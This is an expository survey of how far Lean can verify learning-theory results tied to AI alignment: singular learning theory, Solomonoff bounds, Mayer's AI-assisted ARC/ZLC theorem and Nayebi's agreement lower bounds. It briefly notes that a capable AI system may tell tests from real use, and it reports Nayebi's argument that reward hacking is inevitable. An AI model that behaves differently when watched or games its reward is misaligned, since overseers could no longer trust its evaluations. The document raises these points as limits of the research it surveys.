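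Solomonoff induction, which predicts a sequence by weighting every program that could have produced it, doesn't seem to have a public formalization. Part of its theory doesn't involve programs and could be checked now. If a countable mixture of distributions gives the true one weight v, its predictions of successive bits have a total expected squared error of at most ½ ln(1/v). This bound holds however long the sequence is, and for v = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ it is less than 35. The rest of the theory needs a formal treatment of universal machines in which no program is the beginning of another, and of the quantities that such machines can approximate from below.

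### Verdict

Lean has checked the Rademacher bound, Dudley's integral, Gaussian Lipschitz concentration and the localized error bound with its extra assumptions. It has also checked a linear regression theorem, but the printed statement is too weak to count as the result in the paper. According to its project page, Gupta's library covers the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. The mixture bound behind Solomonoff induction is ready to check, but the full theory needs library support that is still missing.

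All the generalization bounds assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. They don't prove that an AI system that behaves well in training will also behave well in use, because users bring new situations and a capable system may be able to tell tests from real use.

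## Singular learning theory

Generalization bounds in statistical learning theory depend on how flexible a whole class of models is. Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, instead measures complexity by the geometry of the set of parameters that fit the true distribution. Many settings of a neural network's parameters compute the same function, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to how much data the network needs. Watanabe's main theorem concerns Bayesian learning, but some alignment researchers hope that the same geometry also explains which solution ordinary training finds.

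### Regular and singular models

A model assigns a probability distribution p(x | w) to each setting w of its d parameters. Suppose some setting w₀ gives the true distribution. Let K(w) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the one given by w, which is zero exactly when the two are the same. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls the true distribution regular for a model if w₀ is the only zero of K and K curves upwards from w₀ in every direction, and singular otherwise.

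Two small models show the difference. In the two-mean model, each observation is a pair of independent normal numbers with means a and b. In the product model, each observation is one normal number with mean ab. In both models, every variance is 1/2, the true means are 0, and the prior is uniform on the square −1 ≤ a, b ≤ 1. The two-mean model has K = a² + b², so only a = b = 0 fits perfectly. The product model has K = a²b², so every point on either axis fits perfectly.

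Good parameters are much more common in the product model, where K is at most 0.0001 on 5.6% of the square, compared with 0.008% in the two-mean model. Neural networks have the same kind of redundancy. For example, if the weight leaving a unit is 0, the weights entering it have no effect. Watanabe (2024) notes in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* that near a trained network's parameters, the loss usually curves in far fewer directions than there are parameters.

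### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory measures this abundance with a zeta function, where φ is the prior density:

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)ᶻ φ(w) dw.

The integral converges when z has a positive real part. The function extends to all complex numbers except certain poles, where it becomes infinite. The largest pole is at −λ, where λ is the learning coefficient, and the order m of this pole is the multiplicity.

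For the product model, the four quarters of the square contribute equally, so the unit square is enough:

ζ(z) = ∫₀¹ a²ᶻ da · ∫₀¹ b²ᶻ db = 1/(2z + 1)².

This has a pole of order 2 at −1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For the two-mean model, integrating over the disc of radius 1 in polar coordinates gives π/(4(z + 1)), which has a pole of order 1 at −1. The corners of the square add no pole because K is at least 1 there, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

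λ and m also describe the volume of the set of parameters w where K(w) ≤ ε. Levine explains that for small ε, the prior probability of this set is roughly a constant times ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1).

Because Mathlib assigns 0 to divergent integrals, a literal Lean definition of ζ would be 0 at its pole. A formalizer could instead define λ as the supremum of the numbers c for which ∫ K(w)^(−c) φ(w) dw is finite, using an integral that allows infinite values. They could then use the volume formula to define m.

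### The free-energy theorem

The Bayes free energy of n observations is

Fₙ = −log ∫ p(X₁ | w) ⋯ p(Xₙ | w) φ(w) dw.

It is low when the model and prior together predicted the data well. Let Lₙ(w) be the average of −log p(Xᵢ | w). In the regular case, Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + (d/2) log n plus a bounded random remainder. Watanabe's theorem replaces the penalty:

Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + Rₙ.

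The remainder Rₙ converges in distribution. For a million observations, the penalty is 13.8 in the two-mean model and 6.9 − 2.6 = 4.3 in the product model, although both have two parameters. The learning coefficient λ also determines the expected error of the Bayesian average's predictions, which is about λ/n.

The theorem assumes the following conditions. A function is analytic if it equals its Taylor series near every point.

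- The parameter set is closed and bounded, and finitely many analytic functions define its boundary.
- The prior density is a nonnegative analytic function times a positive smooth one.
- The logarithm of the ratio between true and modelled probabilities depends analytically on w and has enough finite moments.
- The mean square of that logarithm is at most a constant times K(w) near the perfect fits.

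The analyticity condition can fail for networks built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, t) and so have a corner at 0.

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) restates the theorem for finitely many possible observations and adds the condition that, for every ε > 0, the parameters with 0 < K(w) ≤ ε have positive prior probability. This condition is slightly too weak, and the theorem should require the perfect fits to have prior probability 0. Suppose the parameter set consists of two separate intervals, each with half the prior. Every parameter in one interval fits perfectly, while in the other K behaves like w² around a single perfect fit. The conditions hold and λ = 1/2, so the theorem implies that the penalty grows like ½ log n. But the perfect fits have prior probability 1/2, so the penalty can't exceed log 2. The gap doesn't affect the paper's main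 result, which needs only an upper bound on the free energy.

### A complete proof for the product model

For the product model, the whole theorem takes a few lines. Let ξ = 2(X₁ + ⋯ + Xₙ)/√n, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Comparing the likelihood of (a, b) with that of w₀ leaves the factor exp(−na²b² + √n·ab·ξ). This depends only on the product t = ab, whose density under the prior is ½ log(1/|t|). Substituting t = s/√n gives

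Fₙ − nLₙ(w₀) = −log [ (1/(2√n)) ∫ (½ log n − log|s|) e^(−s² + ξs) ds ],

with s running from −√n to √n. For large n, the term ½ log n dominates the bracket in the integrand, and the rest of the integral tends to √π·e^(ξ²/4). The right-hand side is therefore

½ log n − log log n + log(4/√π) − ξ²/4,

plus an error that tends to 0. The crossing of the two axes produces the logarithm in the density of t, and that logarithm produces the log log n term.

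The proof uses a change of variables, dominated convergence and a Gaussian integral, all of which are in Mathlib. The error shrinks only at the rate 1/log n. With ξ = 0, it is about 0.13 for a million observations and about half that for a trillion.

### The general proof

Watanabe proved the general theorem in earlier work, and the 2012 paper sets out the parts of the proof. Let Kₙ(w) = Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w₀) be the version of K computed from the sample. The first step is to discard parameters that fit badly. We have nKₙ(w) = nK(w) − √n·ηₙ(w), where ηₙ is a random function describing sampling error. So if the largest value of |ηₙ| stays bounded in probability, parameters with K(w) above a fixed level contribute almost nothing.

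Near the perfect fits, the proof changes coordinates. Hironaka's theorem on resolution of singularities, published in 1964, supplies finitely many coordinate patches w = g(u) in which

K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d),

and the prior density times the volume factor of g equals a positive function times |u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|. This product is called normal-crossing form. Each coordinate with kⱼ > 0 then contributes the number (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ). The smallest such number over all patches is λ, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that attain it. In the product model every kⱼ is 1 and every hⱼ is 0, so both coordinates contribute 1/2.

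One of Watanabe's examples, from a small neural network, isn't in this form:

K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴.

Substituting c = ab(bv − 1) turns it into a²b⁴(v² + 1), with volume factor |ab²|. The coordinate a gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and b gives (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4. The other three patches give no smaller value, so λ = 3/4, half the value of 3/2 for a regular model. Lean's `ring` tactic could check each factorization. It would reject one that the paper prints with a wrong exponent, though the error doesn't change λ.

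This example can even be worked out without resolution. The substitution s = ab + c preserves volume and gives K = s² + a²b⁴. The integral of e^(−nK) then splits into two factors that shrink like n^(−1/2) and n^(−1/4), so the integral shrinks like n^(−3/4).

Once K is in normal-crossing form, the integral shrinks like n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Sampling error is represented by a random function ξₙ(u), which converges in distribution to a Gaussian process, and this convergence gives the limit of Rₙ.

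| Ingredient | What the proof needs | State of the libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding bad parameters | A bound on the largest sampling error | Partly covered by the Lean work on empirical processes |
| Normal-crossing form | Resolution of singularities | Apparently missing |
| Size of the integral | Iterated integrals and dominated convergence | In Mathlib |
| Limit of the remainder | Convergence in distribution of random functions | Apparently missing in the required generality |

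The weaker theorem that Rₙ stays bounded in probability doesn't need the last row. Bounding |ξₙ| by a constant C is enough, because replacing ξₙ with C or −C changes the integral by at most a constant factor. If there are finitely many possible observations, as in Troiani and Murfet's setting, ξₙ is a finite sum of fixed functions multiplied by errors in the observed frequencies, and Chebyshev's inequality gives the bound. A proof assistant could therefore check the normal-crossing case now.

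A formalizer could also prove the general theorem with resolution as an explicit hypothesis, as long as no definition hides it.

### Resolution of singularities in proof libraries

There seems to be no public formal proof of resolution of singularities and no public formalization of Watanabe's theorem. Levine points readers to Mario Brčić's AI Safety Formalization Atlas, a collection of Lean proofs relevant to AI safety, where either would fit well.

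The basic step in resolution is a blow-up, which replaces a point with the set of directions through it. For K = a² + b², setting b = av gives K = a²(1 + v²) with volume factor |a|, so a contributes (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as with polar coordinates. Harder singularities need many blow-ups, and it is hard to choose them so that the process ends. Edward Bierstone and Pierre Milman, in *Resolution of Singularities*, give an elementary constructive proof that repeatedly blows up the places where a certain invariant is largest. A formal version would need analytic manifolds, blow-ups and a proof that the invariant keeps improving.

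That is a large project, but people now attempt larger ones. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) concerns a theorem with a longer and harder proof.

It may be possible to check individual models sooner. *Algorithmic resolution via weighted blowings up* (2020) cites libraries for the computer algebra system Singular that compute resolutions. These libraries could compute candidate patches for a polynomial K, and Lean could check the factorizations. Someone would still have to prove that the patches cover a neighbourhood of the perfect fits, which requires more than checking a polynomial identity.

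### A bound for finite samples

Watanabe's theorem describes a limit and guarantees nothing for a particular n. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, prove a bound that holds for finite samples. A Gibbs posterior weights each parameter by its prior density times exp(−ωn × average training loss), where ω > 0 is a learning rate. Let R(w) be the amount by which the expected loss of w exceeds the lowest possible. Wang and Yang assume that random fluctuations in the excess loss become small when R(w) does, as measured by a constant L. For small enough ω, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of R under the Gibbs posterior is at most

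2/((1 − ωL/2)ωn) · [λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + log(2/δ) + C].

For squared loss, with predictions between −1 and 1 and noise of standard deviation 1, L is 36. The best choice of ω then makes the factor in front 144/n.

The constant C doesn't depend on n, but it can be very large. Suppose a 1,000 × 20 table of ratings has rank 2, and the model writes it as a product of two matrices with inner dimension 10. The model has 10,200 parameters, so a regular model of that size would have a log n coefficient of 5,100, whereas λ is 1,090. For a million observations, λ log n is about 15,000. But the paper's estimate of C is on the order of the squared inner dimension times 1,020 times a logarithm, which is more than a million if the hidden constant factor is about 1. At realistic sample sizes, C would far exceed the saving from the smaller λ.

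The inequality that Wang and Yang prove just before λ appears may interest a formalizer more. In place of the terms with λ, m and C, it has

−log ∫ exp(−cnR(w)) φ(w) dw, with c = (1 + ωL/2)ω/2.

Its proof combines two bounds on exponential moments with a standard variational formula for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It does not require resolution of singularities or the convergence of an empirical process.

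### The link to Solomonoff induction

Troiani and Murfet connect λ with the length of programs. Let M(x) be the probability that a universal machine, fed random bits, produces output beginning with x. For data from a computable model that satisfies the free-energy theorem's conditions, they prove that

−log M(X₁⋯Xₙ) ≤ nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder.

The proof constructs one program that generates data while choosing a random parameter to increasing precision. Before observation t, the program narrows the parameter to a cell small enough that using the cell's centre changes the log-probability by at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, so the probability the program gives to any data sequence is within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian model's. This comparison uses only finite sums and simple integrals.

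The result is only an upper bound, and often a loose one. If the true distribution is computable, another program can sample from it directly, which gives a bound of nLₙ(w₀) plus a constant, with no log n term. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that λ measures the length of the shortest description.

### Estimates in neural networks

Alignment researchers mostly use a local learning coefficient, which describes the parameters near the solution w* that training reached. To estimate it, they raise the likelihood to the power 1/log n, multiply it by the prior, and use sampling to average nLₙ(w) over the resulting distribution. This average exceeds nLₙ(w₀) by about λ log n, by another theorem of Watanabe's. The calculation requires neither the true distribution nor a resolution of singularities.

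Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, tested a related estimator on a case with a known answer. The model was a mixture of two normal distributions with three parameters, and the data came from a single normal distribution, for which λ = 0.75. Across 1,000 simulations, the estimates averaged 0.835 with 50 observations and 0.764 with 1,000 observations, where their standard deviation was still 0.139.

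The usual sampler for large networks is gradient descent with added noise, started at w*. Watanabe's theorem covers exact averages, not the output of a sampler that runs for a limited time in a space with millions of dimensions.

The estimated coefficient sometimes jumps during training, and researchers interpret the jumps as stages in which new internal structure forms. According to Levine's 2026 survey, most of this work uses relatively small networks and has only preliminary validation. He also reports that related estimators have found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a billion-parameter language model, though this count doesn't show how many of them the model uses.

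The quantity being estimated may also be undefined between stages. In simple linear networks, the pauses between stages occur near saddle points, where the loss falls in some directions. Near a saddle such as a² − b², the volume of the set of parameters with loss at most ε doesn't tend to 0 as ε does, so the set has no volume exponent, though the estimator still returns a number. One of Levine's open problems is to find a suitable definition at these saddles and to prove or refute that the resulting quantity rises as the loss falls.

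### What gradient descent selects

In Bayesian learning, the neighbourhoods with the smallest local λ hold a growing share of the posterior. Levine calls it "a central open question" whether the same geometry predicts what gradient descent selects.

The two can differ even in the product model. All its perfect fits have local λ = 1/2, but the crossing has the higher multiplicity, so the posterior slowly concentrates there. The box where a and b both lie between −0.1 and 0.1 makes up 1% of the square. With a million observations that average exactly 0, it holds about 42% of the posterior, and reaching 90% would take about 10³⁹ observations.

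Gradient descent with very small steps behaves differently because it keeps a² − b² constant. Starting from a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, it stops at a ≈ 0.62 and b = 0, well away from the crossing. From a random starting point in the square, it ends in the small box about 3.5% of the time.

This example leaves out the noise in practical training, which may bring training closer to Bayesian inference. Levine cites work by Khan and Rue that derives stochastic gradient descent and other optimizers as approximations to a single Bayesian rule. A theorem would have to bound the error of that approximation for a particular network and training procedure.

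Another of Levine's problems is about whether a small λ goes with a mechanism that people can understand, in a network with one hidden layer that adds numbers modulo p. In some exact solutions, each hidden unit uses sines and cosines of a single frequency. The problem is to prove or refute that, in a region containing such a solution, every exact solution with the smallest local λ has this form. The first interesting case has p = 5 and nine hidden units, which is small enough for computer algebra to help.

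### Verdict

A proof assistant can now check the free-energy theorem for the product model, and the version with a bounded remainder for models that are already in normal-crossing form and have finitely many possible observations. Checking Watanabe's general theorem requires mathematics that the library doesn't yet have, mainly resolution of singularities.

The form of Wang and Yang's inequality without λ is ready to check. Troiani and Murfet's comparison between their program and the Bayesian model is also ready, but their bound on M needs resolution of singularities and a formal theory of universal machines.

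No theorem establishes that jumps in the estimated coefficient mark new internal structure, or that gradient descent tends towards solutions with a small λ. Even a proof of the second claim wouldn't establish that those solutions are safe. Levine points out that the theory does not distinguish intended behaviour from a shortcut that matches it on the training data.

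## A prediction theorem published with its Lean proof

*Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (Mayer, 2026) presents a new theorem together with a Lean proof, whereas Watanabe's theorem has been known for years and still has no formal proof. Mayer's theorem answers a question from the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy about two ways of writing a short description of a sequence of letters. The answer affects how many mistakes one of her prediction algorithms is guaranteed to avoid.

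### Prediction by copying

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so Kosoy (2026) looks for predictors that run fast and make provably few mistakes on sequences with a simple structure in *Stringological sequence prediction I*. A predictor guesses each letter of a word before seeing it. A complexity measure C assigns a number C(x) to each word x. A predictor is statistically efficient for C if, for some fixed k, it makes at most (C(x) + 1) · (log n)^k mistakes on each word x of length n.

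One of her predictors is based on LZ77, a compression method that cuts a word into blocks, each of which is either a new letter or a copy of an earlier stretch. The predictor looks at every place from which the current block might have been copied and guesses the most common next letter among them. A wrong guess rules out at least half of these places, and at least one continues to match until the block ends. Counting a possible mistake on the first letter, the predictor makes at most 1 + log₂ n mistakes per block for a word of n letters, or 20 per block for a word of a million letters.

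Copying whole stretches doesn't capture patterns that are spread out, such as a word whose even and odd positions follow separate rules. In *Stringological sequence prediction II*, Kosoy (2026) introduces two measures for such patterns, one based on interleaving and the other on copying.

### Both measures on a seven-letter word

Zipping several pieces means taking one letter from each in turn and stopping at the first missing letter. For example, zipping abc, AB and 1234 gives aA1bB2c. A zipline program builds a word by zipping letters and previously built pieces, and it can use a piece any number of times. Each zip has at least two entries, and the program's size is the total number of entries in its zips. The zipline complexity ZLC(x) is the size of the smallest program whose output begins with x.

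For x = aaabbbb, this program has six entries:

- q = zip(a, b, b) = abb
- output = zip(q, q, q) = aaabbbbbb

A program with five entries can output at most six letters, so ZLC(x) = 6.

An arithmetic repetition system describes a word using literals and equations. A literal gives the letter at one position. An equation equates the letters along one arithmetic progression of positions with those along another, which may have a different step. Every position needs either a literal or an equation that copies its letter from an earlier position. The arithmetic repetition complexity ARC(x) of a word x is the smallest total number of literals and equations in a system that describes x.

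Numbering the positions from 0, aaabbbb needs four:

- Position 0 is a.
- Position 3 is b.
- Positions 1 and 2 match positions 0 and 1.
- Positions 4, 5 and 6 match positions 3, 4 and 5.

The first a and the first b each need a literal, and no single equation can cover the rest, so ARC(x) = 4. The copying description is shorter here, and Mayer shows that it can be exponentially shorter. Kosoy asks instead how much longer it can be.

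### The best exponent is 1/4

Kosoy proved that ARC(x) ≤ 2(∛(2n) + 1)·ZLC(x) for every word of length n, and asked whether the factor has to grow like ∛n. Mayer proves that it doesn't:

ARC(x) ≤ 2n^(1/4)·ZLC(x).

A companion theorem shows that no smaller exponent would do. There are constants C > 0 and n₀ such that for every n ≥ n₀, some word of length n in the letters 0 and 1 satisfies

ARC(x) ≥ n^(1/4)·exp(−C√(log n · log log n))·ZLC(x).

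The exponential term shrinks more slowly than any negative power of n, so it doesn't change the exponent.

Kosoy's predictor for ARC runs in polynomial time and makes O(ARC(x) log n) mistakes. If ARC were never more than a power of log n times ZLC, the same predictor would also be statistically efficient for ZLC. No known polynomial-time predictor is. The companion theorem rules out that argument, but the predictor still makes only O(n^(1/4)·ZLC(x)·log n) mistakes. For a word of a trillion letters, the new bound on the ratio of ARC to ZLC is 2,000, down from about 25,200.

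The companion theorem is about descriptions, so it doesn't show that the predictor makes many mistakes on the hard words, or that a different predictor couldn't do better. The hard words have a zipline complexity of roughly √n, and it is still open whether ARC can be far larger for much simpler words, whose zipline complexity is only a power of log n. Even with the smallest parameters the construction permits, the hard word has at least 2¹⁸⁴³² letters, so the lower bound doesn't directly apply to any sequence a computer could store.

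### Where the exponent comes from

The difficulty arises when a program uses one piece with different steps. Mayer illustrates this with a larger program for the same word:

- q = zip(a, b, b) = abb
- r = zip(q, q) = aabbbb
- output = zip(r, q) = aaabbbb

The piece q now appears three times: at positions 0 and 4; at positions 1, 3 and 5; and at positions 2 and 6. Its first letter appears earliest at position 0, where q has step 4. Its second letter appears earliest at position 3, where q has step 2. An equation can only copy from an earlier position, so no single appearance of q can serve as the original for the others. Each change in which appearance comes first may require extra equations.

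Of two appearances of a piece, the one with the larger step can put a letter at an earlier position only near the start of the piece. Suppose letter t of the piece is at position st + i in one appearance and at s*t + i* in another, with s > s* and i* < s*. If the first position is earlier, then (s − s*)t < i* − i < s*, so t < s*. For t > 0 this gives t² < s*t ≤ st + i < n, and therefore t < √n.

The proof of the upper bound uses a threshold μ. It treats letters near the start of each piece one at a time, which adds at most μ to the bound per entry of the program. Beyond the threshold, it copies whole stretches, and because few appearances still lead there, these add about √n/μ per entry. The sum μ + √n/μ is smallest when μ = n^(1/4). For a trillion letters, both terms are then 1,000.

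Mayer proves the lower bound by building a program in which H appearances of the same piece take turns leading, and filling the stretches where each one leads with random bits. An equation that copies u bits from independent sources is true with probability about 2⁻ᵘ, and only about n⁴ candidate equations matter, so with u = 5 log₂ n it is very unlikely that any of them is true. Each true equation can copy only about (log n)² of the new bits, so the copying description needs almost H equations per entry of the program. The construction needs words of length about H⁴, so H is about n^(1/4).

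If every use of a piece has the same step, the leader never changes. Kosoy calls such programs synchronous and proves that ARC(x) is at most the size of the smallest synchronous program. The six-entry program above is synchronous, but the seven-entry one isn't. In *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026), she restricts the programs further to get a predictor that also needs little memory.

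### What the Lean proof covers

Mayer reports that Lean has accepted every numbered definition, statement and proof step in the paper's own development, using only Lean's standard axioms. The exceptions are some comparisons with other measures that depend on results from the literature.

| Result | Status in Lean |
|---|---|
| Upper bound, lower bound and best exponent | Proved |
| Kosoy's inequality for synchronous programs | Proved |
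| Kosoy's basic lemma on where a piece's letters appear | Proved |
| Comparisons that use other cited results | Proved with those results as hypotheses, or left on paper |
| Mistake bound for Kosoy's predictor | Not formalized |

The last row matters most for prediction. Lean has checked the relationship between the two measures, but the step from ARC to a number of mistakes still depends on Kosoy's pen-and-paper proof.

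The formal statements differ from the text in form, for example by giving explicit constants where the text uses O-notation. This is an improvement because it rules out an unnoticed dependence on n, which the constants in the Lean theorem on linear regression could have.

Having both bounds also protects against mistakes in the definitions. If a mistake left every word without a valid program, ZLC would always be 0, Lean's default for the minimum of an empty set, and the lower bound would be trivial. But the upper bound would then imply that ARC is always 0, which is false, so its proof would fail. A similar mistake is possible in the exponent, because Lean evaluates 1/4 as 0 if it treats the numbers as whole numbers. The upper bound would then become ARC(x) ≤ 2·ZLC(x), which contradicts the correct lower bound.

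### Who did the work

AI systems did most of the work on the paper. Mayer used Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra, and had each company's models review the other's work. Codex found the first proof that the gap grows like a power of n, with exponent 1/6, and the first upper bound with exponent 1/4, which had an extra logarithmic factor. Claude Opus found the first matching lower bound and, later, the simpler proof of the upper bound that the paper uses. Claude agents wrote the Lean code and drafted the text, and Codex checked whether the formal statements matched it. Codex also audited the full paper four times and found errors that had to be corrected in three of those audits.

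Mayer chose the question and the research directions, asked for a better exponent and simpler proofs, and edited the text. He read the main text in full and read the appendices for their arguments. He also compared the paper with the main Lean definitions and the statements of the three main results, as given in the project's README.

This is a sensible place to focus human review, because a badly translated intermediate lemma can't make the main theorem false. An outside reader should still confirm that the README matches the code. Independent review would also help because Mayer and Kosoy both work at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory.

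### How the predictors relate to alignment

Kosoy is known in alignment for her learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of learning agents that can support guarantees about their behaviour. Prediction is part of any such theory. Idealised agents often use Solomonoff induction to predict their surroundings, and a fast predictor with a proven mistake bound could replace it in a more realistic model.

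None of this is stated formally in the first two papers of the series. Kosoy presents sequence prediction as a classical problem in AI and statistics, and the definitions and theorems involve no agent, goals or human overseer. The UK's AI Security Institute helped fund the first paper. A formal link would need at least an agent that acts on the predictions and a measure of how much harm each mistake does. The mistake bound doesn't restrict when errors occur, and it counts them all equally, even though a single wrong prediction about a dangerous action could matter more than thousands of harmless ones.

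### Nayebi's lower bounds

Aran Nayebi's lower bounds, from a paper for the AAAI conference in January 2026, are explicitly about alignment. In his model, N agents, who may be people or AI systems, start with their own probabilities and exchange messages about M objectives. They agree if, for each objective, any two agents' expected values differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. His first proposition says that for some objectives and starting probabilities, every protocol must exchange

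Ω(MN² log(1/ε)) bits,

where Ω(·) means "at least a constant multiple of". This holds even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

No formal proof of this or his other bounds seems to be public. A formalizer would have to choose the constant before M, N and ε, and exclude a few edge cases, such as N = 1, where the formula is positive but a single agent needs no messages, and δ = 1, where any group agrees without communicating. They would also have to specify whether a message to everybody counts once or once per recipient, which can change the total by a factor of N − 1.

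The proposition alone doesn't support Nayebi's conclusion that aligning AI with all human values is intractable. For two agents, a million values and ε = 0.01, the expression comes to about 27 million bits, or 3.3 megabytes. The number of bits becomes prohibitive if the number of objectives grows with the number of possible states of the world, which may be exponentially large. Nayebi gives this as a worst case, but whether human values resemble it is an empirical question. Under further assumptions about how the agents communicate, he proves bounds that grow directly with the number of states, and he uses them to argue that reward hacking is inevitable in large environments. These are also worst-case results, so applying them to a particular system requires evidence that its objectives are as hard as those constructed in the proofs.

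### Verdict

Lean has checked Mayer's theorem, including both bounds and the exponent. The mistake bound for the LZ77 predictor is ready to check, and the one for the ARC predictor probably is too. The claim that these predictors run in polynomial time can't be checked until the library has a usable theory of running time. Nayebi's first proposition looks ready to check, since it involves only finite probability and counting messages.

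It is not a theorem that Kosoy's predictors are useful for alignment, or that aligning AI with all human values is intractable.
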